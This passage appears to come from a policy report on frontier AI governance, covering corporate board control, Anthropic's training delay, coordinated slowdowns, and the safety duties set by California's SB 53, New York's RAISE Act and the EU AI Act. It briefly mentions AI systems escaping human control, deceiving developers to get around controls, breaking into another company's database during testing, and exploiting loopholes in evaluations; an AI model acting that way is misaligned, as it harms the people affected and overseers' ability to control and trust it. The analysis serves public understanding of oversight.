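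The directors had the legal right to remove Altman without anyone's permission, but they needed staff and money to keep OpenAI going. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and many of them stood to profit from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the board offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

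The board caused part of its own trouble by refusing to explain its decision, which left staff with no reason to support it. But Anthropic's trust would face much the same problem if its directors dismissed Amodei. The decision would need acceptance from employees whose wealth depends on the share price, and from the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's chips and own part of the company.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority. A committee of the foundation's board can also halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the restructuring, obtained a commitment that directors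 would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, which is stricter than the three-way balance at Anthropic.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) nevertheless called Anthropic's public benefit status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation. It's hard to see why, since OpenAI's company now has the same legal form and its foundation has more direct powers. The better argument for Anthropic's structure is that its trustees are more independent. They don't run the company or gain financially as it grows. OpenAI's foundation does grow richer as the company does, and at the time of the restructuring its board had almost the same members as the company's, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

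Neither body is publicly known to have overruled a chief executive on safety, so the comparison rests on legal documents. In November 2023, OpenAI's legal documents gave its board all the power it needed to overrule the chief executive.

### Slowing down together

A company's owners may tolerate a delay more readily if its rivals are delaying too. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one developer would mainly change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check on the others (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic conceded that this would be hard, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that cheated could take the lead.

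In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let in outside evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress would depend on agreement among companies and, later, governments.

His main rivals responded warmly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. A company that says everyone should slow down gives up nothing until somebody sets a date or a limit.

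Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared capability thresholds, which would avoid some of the difficulty of agreeing on dates. The leading company would have to pause at the threshold but would not necessarily lose its lead. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and each needs two months to build the safeguards for a dangerous new level of capability. If only A stops at that level, its lead shrinks to one month. If the safeguards take four months, B overtakes it. If both companies stop at that level, A keeps its three-month lead because B has to pause for the same work when it gets there.

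It works only if the companies measure capability the same way and trust each other's results. That would be difficult, since Anthropic and METR struggled to tell whether Anthropic had crossed even its own threshold for automated AI research.

OpenAI made its own commitment on the day Anthropic announced its delay. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches complains that their post had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

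### Competition law, Trump and China

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal in the United States. American courts generally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as unlawful without asking whether it did any harm, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the law does not allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable.

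Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because the company acted alone. A shared safety standard, under which each company must pass the same test before going further, would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to postpone all training until January. But a standard that nobody can meet for six months can look very similar to such an agreement. Amodei has asked for an exemption, and existing lawsuits over alleged coordination give other chief executives a good reason to want one before they sign anything.

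President Trump, whose administration could help grant a slowdown, rejected the September call for one, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg said developers should regulate themselves, without anyone's permission or a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Later that month Trump and Zuckerberg both signed the White House Accord, so they were willing to support safety controls that didn't slow development.

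Sacks's objection has some force, but it assumes that Amodei's resignation would slow the technology down. Amodei thinks other companies would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. Someone who simply wanted to run an AI company would say the same thing, so we can't judge his motive from the argument alone.

Chinese developers are outside all of these arrangements. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei thinks the United States can risk slowing down somewhat if it also keeps advanced chips out of China. He welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other, though it doesn't require either to slow down.

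He may be overestimating the American lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. One index is weak evidence, and American companies have stronger models they haven't released. But if the lead is about two months rather than twelve, a six-week delay would use up most of it.

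### What critics make of the delay

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay happened. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. One critic on X suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as moral restraint.

The strongest evidence against that theory is the prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training of a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably rescheduled something. METR's staff inside Anthropic could clear up most of the remaining doubt by confirming when the run starts and what the company finished beforehand.

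In the prospectus, Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk to the business, but five weeks later it presented the delay to the public as an example for the industry. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic also made "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core of its business plan, and treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

The dates don't fit very well with the impression this gives that safety served the share offering. Anthropic had already sold its shares when the essay appeared, and before the sale it had mentioned the delay only as a drawback. The company might still benefit from a higher share price when it next raises money, and a reputation for care helps with recruitment, but none of this means the security work is fake.

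Other critics think the delay is part of a campaign for rules that protect large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the video company Argil, argues that developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. His argument is a serious objection to some possible laws but a weak one to the delay, because the delay gives Anthropic's competitors six weeks to catch up.

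Many safety advocates object that Anthropic is doing far too little. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, spoke to them. In the protesters' view, a company that waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one is still practising recursive self-improvement.

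Anthropic can reply that the delay is one of several sacrifices. In October Amodei said that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. The company has also never said that it aims to stop. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing".

That reply is consistent, but it doesn't answer the advocates' point about the size of the danger. Mowshowitz, in a second post as thezvi, argues that Amodei doesn't support his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, six weeks of security work and 100 more people on safety are a useful improvement, but if advanced AI needs years of research before anyone can control it, Anthropic has delayed a dangerous project from November to January. Amodei writes that Anthropic would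 stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that moment or act on it.

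## California, New York and the European Union: safety duties in law

No law required Anthropic to delay its training run, and most of the promises frontier developers have made were also voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now make some of these commitments compulsory. All three require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report on the results, but let them set most of their own rules.

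The table's EU column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | In general, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and offered in the EU |
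| Before release | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of the model's risks by launch | Same, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement | Judge the risks acceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a full report by launch |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Assess risks throughout development and use |
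| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report | Protection for safety staff who go to certain officials, managers or colleagues | No section on this | Protection under a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

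### California's SB 53

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

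A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. This is the biggest change from the voluntary pledges, because California can now seek a fine from a company that violates its own framework. A company could still withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The report due at launch has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's six-week delay for Grok 4 would probably break this rule today. Google could cite the law's exemption for releases made mainly to evaluate a model, but that would be hard to argue for an "experimental" model that anyone can use for free.

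The fines are tiny for companies of this size. In March 2026 OpenAI was taking in $1 million about every 22 minutes. In the two-firm game, only a fine above 25 would make a firm test. That is about a quarter of what the firm earns by rushing while its rival tests. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information at launch and report serious incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large developers.

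SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to deal with it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which would be difficult if it never put its reasons in writing.

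But the list does not include outside evaluators, so this section probably does not protect someone dismissed for talking to METR, as Tomek Korbak says he was at OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the Act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The privacy association IAPP reports that the original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

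The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in some ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, even if its investigation isn't finished. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so New York could become considerably stricter without passing another law.

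To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, and the company doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of the American one, so its rules cover more models. The AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties for the most advanced models: test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on.

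The Code of Practice fills in the Act's details. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (METR, 2026). Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

Of the three sets of rules, the EU's has the clearest duty to stop. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after leaving a margin for error. This is similar to the commitment Anthropic removed from its policy. Here too, the company chooses the criteria and makes the judgement, but it has to justify both to the AI Office, which can challenge its reasoning.

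The Code also gives outside evaluators more access and more freedom to publish. According to METR, it recommends at least 20 business days of access to a new frontier model before release. By comparison, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A company must also give some evaluators free access after release, and normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

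Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for Anthropic would be 3% of its yearly turnover, or about $2 billion at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

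### Washington's opposition and the first years of enforcement

Federal law could preempt, or override, parts of the state laws. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order that IAPP describes as an attempt to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the larger threat is a new act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

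Congress could also replace the state laws with something stronger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei opposes broad preemption and describes his own proposals as a minimum. Such a minimum would leave states free to go further.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the state laws work, because both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public records laws. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, and New York will follow a year later.

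Illinois has gone further on outside checks. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

### OpenAI's legal framework and its stricter internal rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how a company turns these laws into procedures. It is OpenAI's official safety framework in California and the public summary of its EU framework. It doesn't mention the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force.

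OpenAI uses some of the same documents to comply with California and EU law. It writes one kind of report on each covered model, which counts as a transparency report in California and a model report in the EU. For incidents, staff follow a single response plan and then work out which authorities they have to tell.

Other parts come from only one law. OpenAI publishes important changes to the framework within 30 days, as California requires. For the EU, it considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It also assesses the risk of harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the American laws don't list. OpenAI calls this work "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release is often more useful than testing beforehand. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees compliance with the EU rules.

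OpenAI keeps many of its stricter rules elsewhere. Its Preparedness Framework applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, and its requirements for Critical models start during development. OpenAI also has separate rules, introduced from August 2026, that include a 30-minute limit for serious alerts, safety cases and a ban on live internet access in training. None of the three laws specifically requires these measures.

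OpenAI has a legal reason to keep two documents. California can seek a fine if the company breaks the framework it published under SB 53, so every extra promise in that framework creates a legal risk. The wording is therefore cautious. For example, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, which would make it difficult to penalise the company for not consulting any. But OpenAI can't safely ignore its other document, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

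### A dangerous capability two weeks before launch

Suppose a large California company plans to launch a model on 1 March 2027, when all three laws will be in force. The company does business in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU Code. On 15 February its testers discover that the model can break into well-protected networks without human help. Nobody has been harmed, and the model has not left the test environment.

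| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must document | The risk assessment and its results | Same as California | Detailed reasons why the risk is acceptable, with test results and safeguards |
| Whom it must tell | The public by 1 March; the state in its next summary, if the finding affects internal use | Same as California | The AI Office by 1 March |
| What it must do | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework and keep its disclosure statement current | Add safeguards and reassess the risk, or hold the model back |
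| Who can stop the launch | Nobody under SB 53 | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act | No official has to approve it, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

In California and New York, the discovery doesn't trigger an urgent report, because a reportable incident generally involves actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly adds to catastrophic risk.

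The company's own framework could still prevent the launch. If the framework requires filters that will take six weeks to build, launching on 1 March without them would break the law. But the company could apparently get around this by weakening the requirement on 20 February, launching on 1 March and publishing the change with its reasons by 22 March. It would have to avoid misleading anyone in the meantime, but the public might learn about the weaker rule only after the launch.

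The EU rules require more of the company. The Code recommends giving outside evaluators 20 working days, and two weeks contain only ten, so the evaluators would need to have started on an earlier version. The company also has to explain what could make its conclusion about the risk wrong and provide at least five random examples from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 March.

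The AI Office may therefore learn the details only on launch day. A recall could still limit the damage, unless the model was open-weight.

If a signatory's model breaks into another company's database during testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the EU Code gives the signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. California and New York might not require a report if nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer.

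### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety research. The EU Code comes closest, by requiring management to oversee "appropriate" resources, including staff, money and computing power, for people who manage severe risks. It gives no figure, and a company could probably comply by funding a good testing team without doing any long-term alignment research.

The laws would also do little for a team in the position of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers. California could argue that a company's promise of computing power was a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith when made, so the state would have trouble making that case if executives changed their minds later.

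The laws set no minimum length for testing and no maximum level of risk. The California and New York laws also don't require outside testers. A company must disclose the extent to which it used them, but it can meet this duty by truthfully stating that it used none.

Models that companies never release mostly escape public scrutiny. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have required OpenAI to publish a report under California law, but the company cancelled the model. If staff used it, the state might receive a confidential summary of the risks. METR notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before sale.

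The American laws also don't cover ordinary harms. If a chatbot contributed to one person's suicide, the death would not meet the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the family would have to sue for negligence or product liability. The EU Code does cover such a case, and gives the developer ten days to report a death once it learns that its model was involved.

The laws also depend heavily on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A company could describe its tests accurately and satisfy every reporting rule, yet still badly misjudge what its model can do.

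### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but Amodei now thinks transparency rules aren't enough. Earlier in 2026 the company proposed mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

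In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.
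4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The last principle could stop training as well as release. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker, and would let a qualified agency extend it. If a company finished a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each model from helping much to build the next one.

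In the example above, an agency with these powers could forbid the launch until the filters worked. That would change the company's incentives far more than a $1 million fine, because the company would earn nothing by rushing a model it couldn't sell. The rule would also bind competitors, whereas Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait doesn't slow Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

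The most obvious objection is the burden the agency would impose, the largest part of which would probably come from blocking safe models by mistake. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the agency's tests catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The agency would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. That could still be worthwhile if a dangerous model might cause a catastrophe and a safe one is delayed only a few weeks. Year-long blocks would be much harder to defend, so the agency would need a quick way to order further tests and hear appeals.

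Protecting sensitive information is also a problem. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it feared that rivals could use the details to speed up their own work, and an agency with such details from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. But the agency doesn't need copies of everything. Illinois, for example, will let companies require auditors to read sensitive material on site. The EU already requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted reports, except for information that national security laws protect.

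The rules would burden smaller firms more. If testing a model cost a hypothetical $20 million, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. Anthropic's earlier proposal exempts most start-ups by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research a year. But an exempt company may eventually be able to build a dangerous model cheaply, so Anthropic suggests reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

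Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused Anthropic of helping large companies write the rules, also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. This is a serious objection, since a government could block a model because it disliked the company or the model's political answers. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting the company challenge them in court would reduce that danger, although court cases can take longer than a model's useful life.

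The objection about China is the hardest to answer. An American agency couldn't stop a Chinese company from training a model, or easily stop people from downloading one with open weights. The waiting period would also lose time with every generation of models. If each new model speeds up research by 25%, a 90-day wait loses 18 days, or 54 days over three generations. That is less than a third of a six-month lead but most of a two-month one. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, protect American models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers.

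Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, whereas Amodei's plan would let a company build such a system once it had passed the tests and waited long enough.
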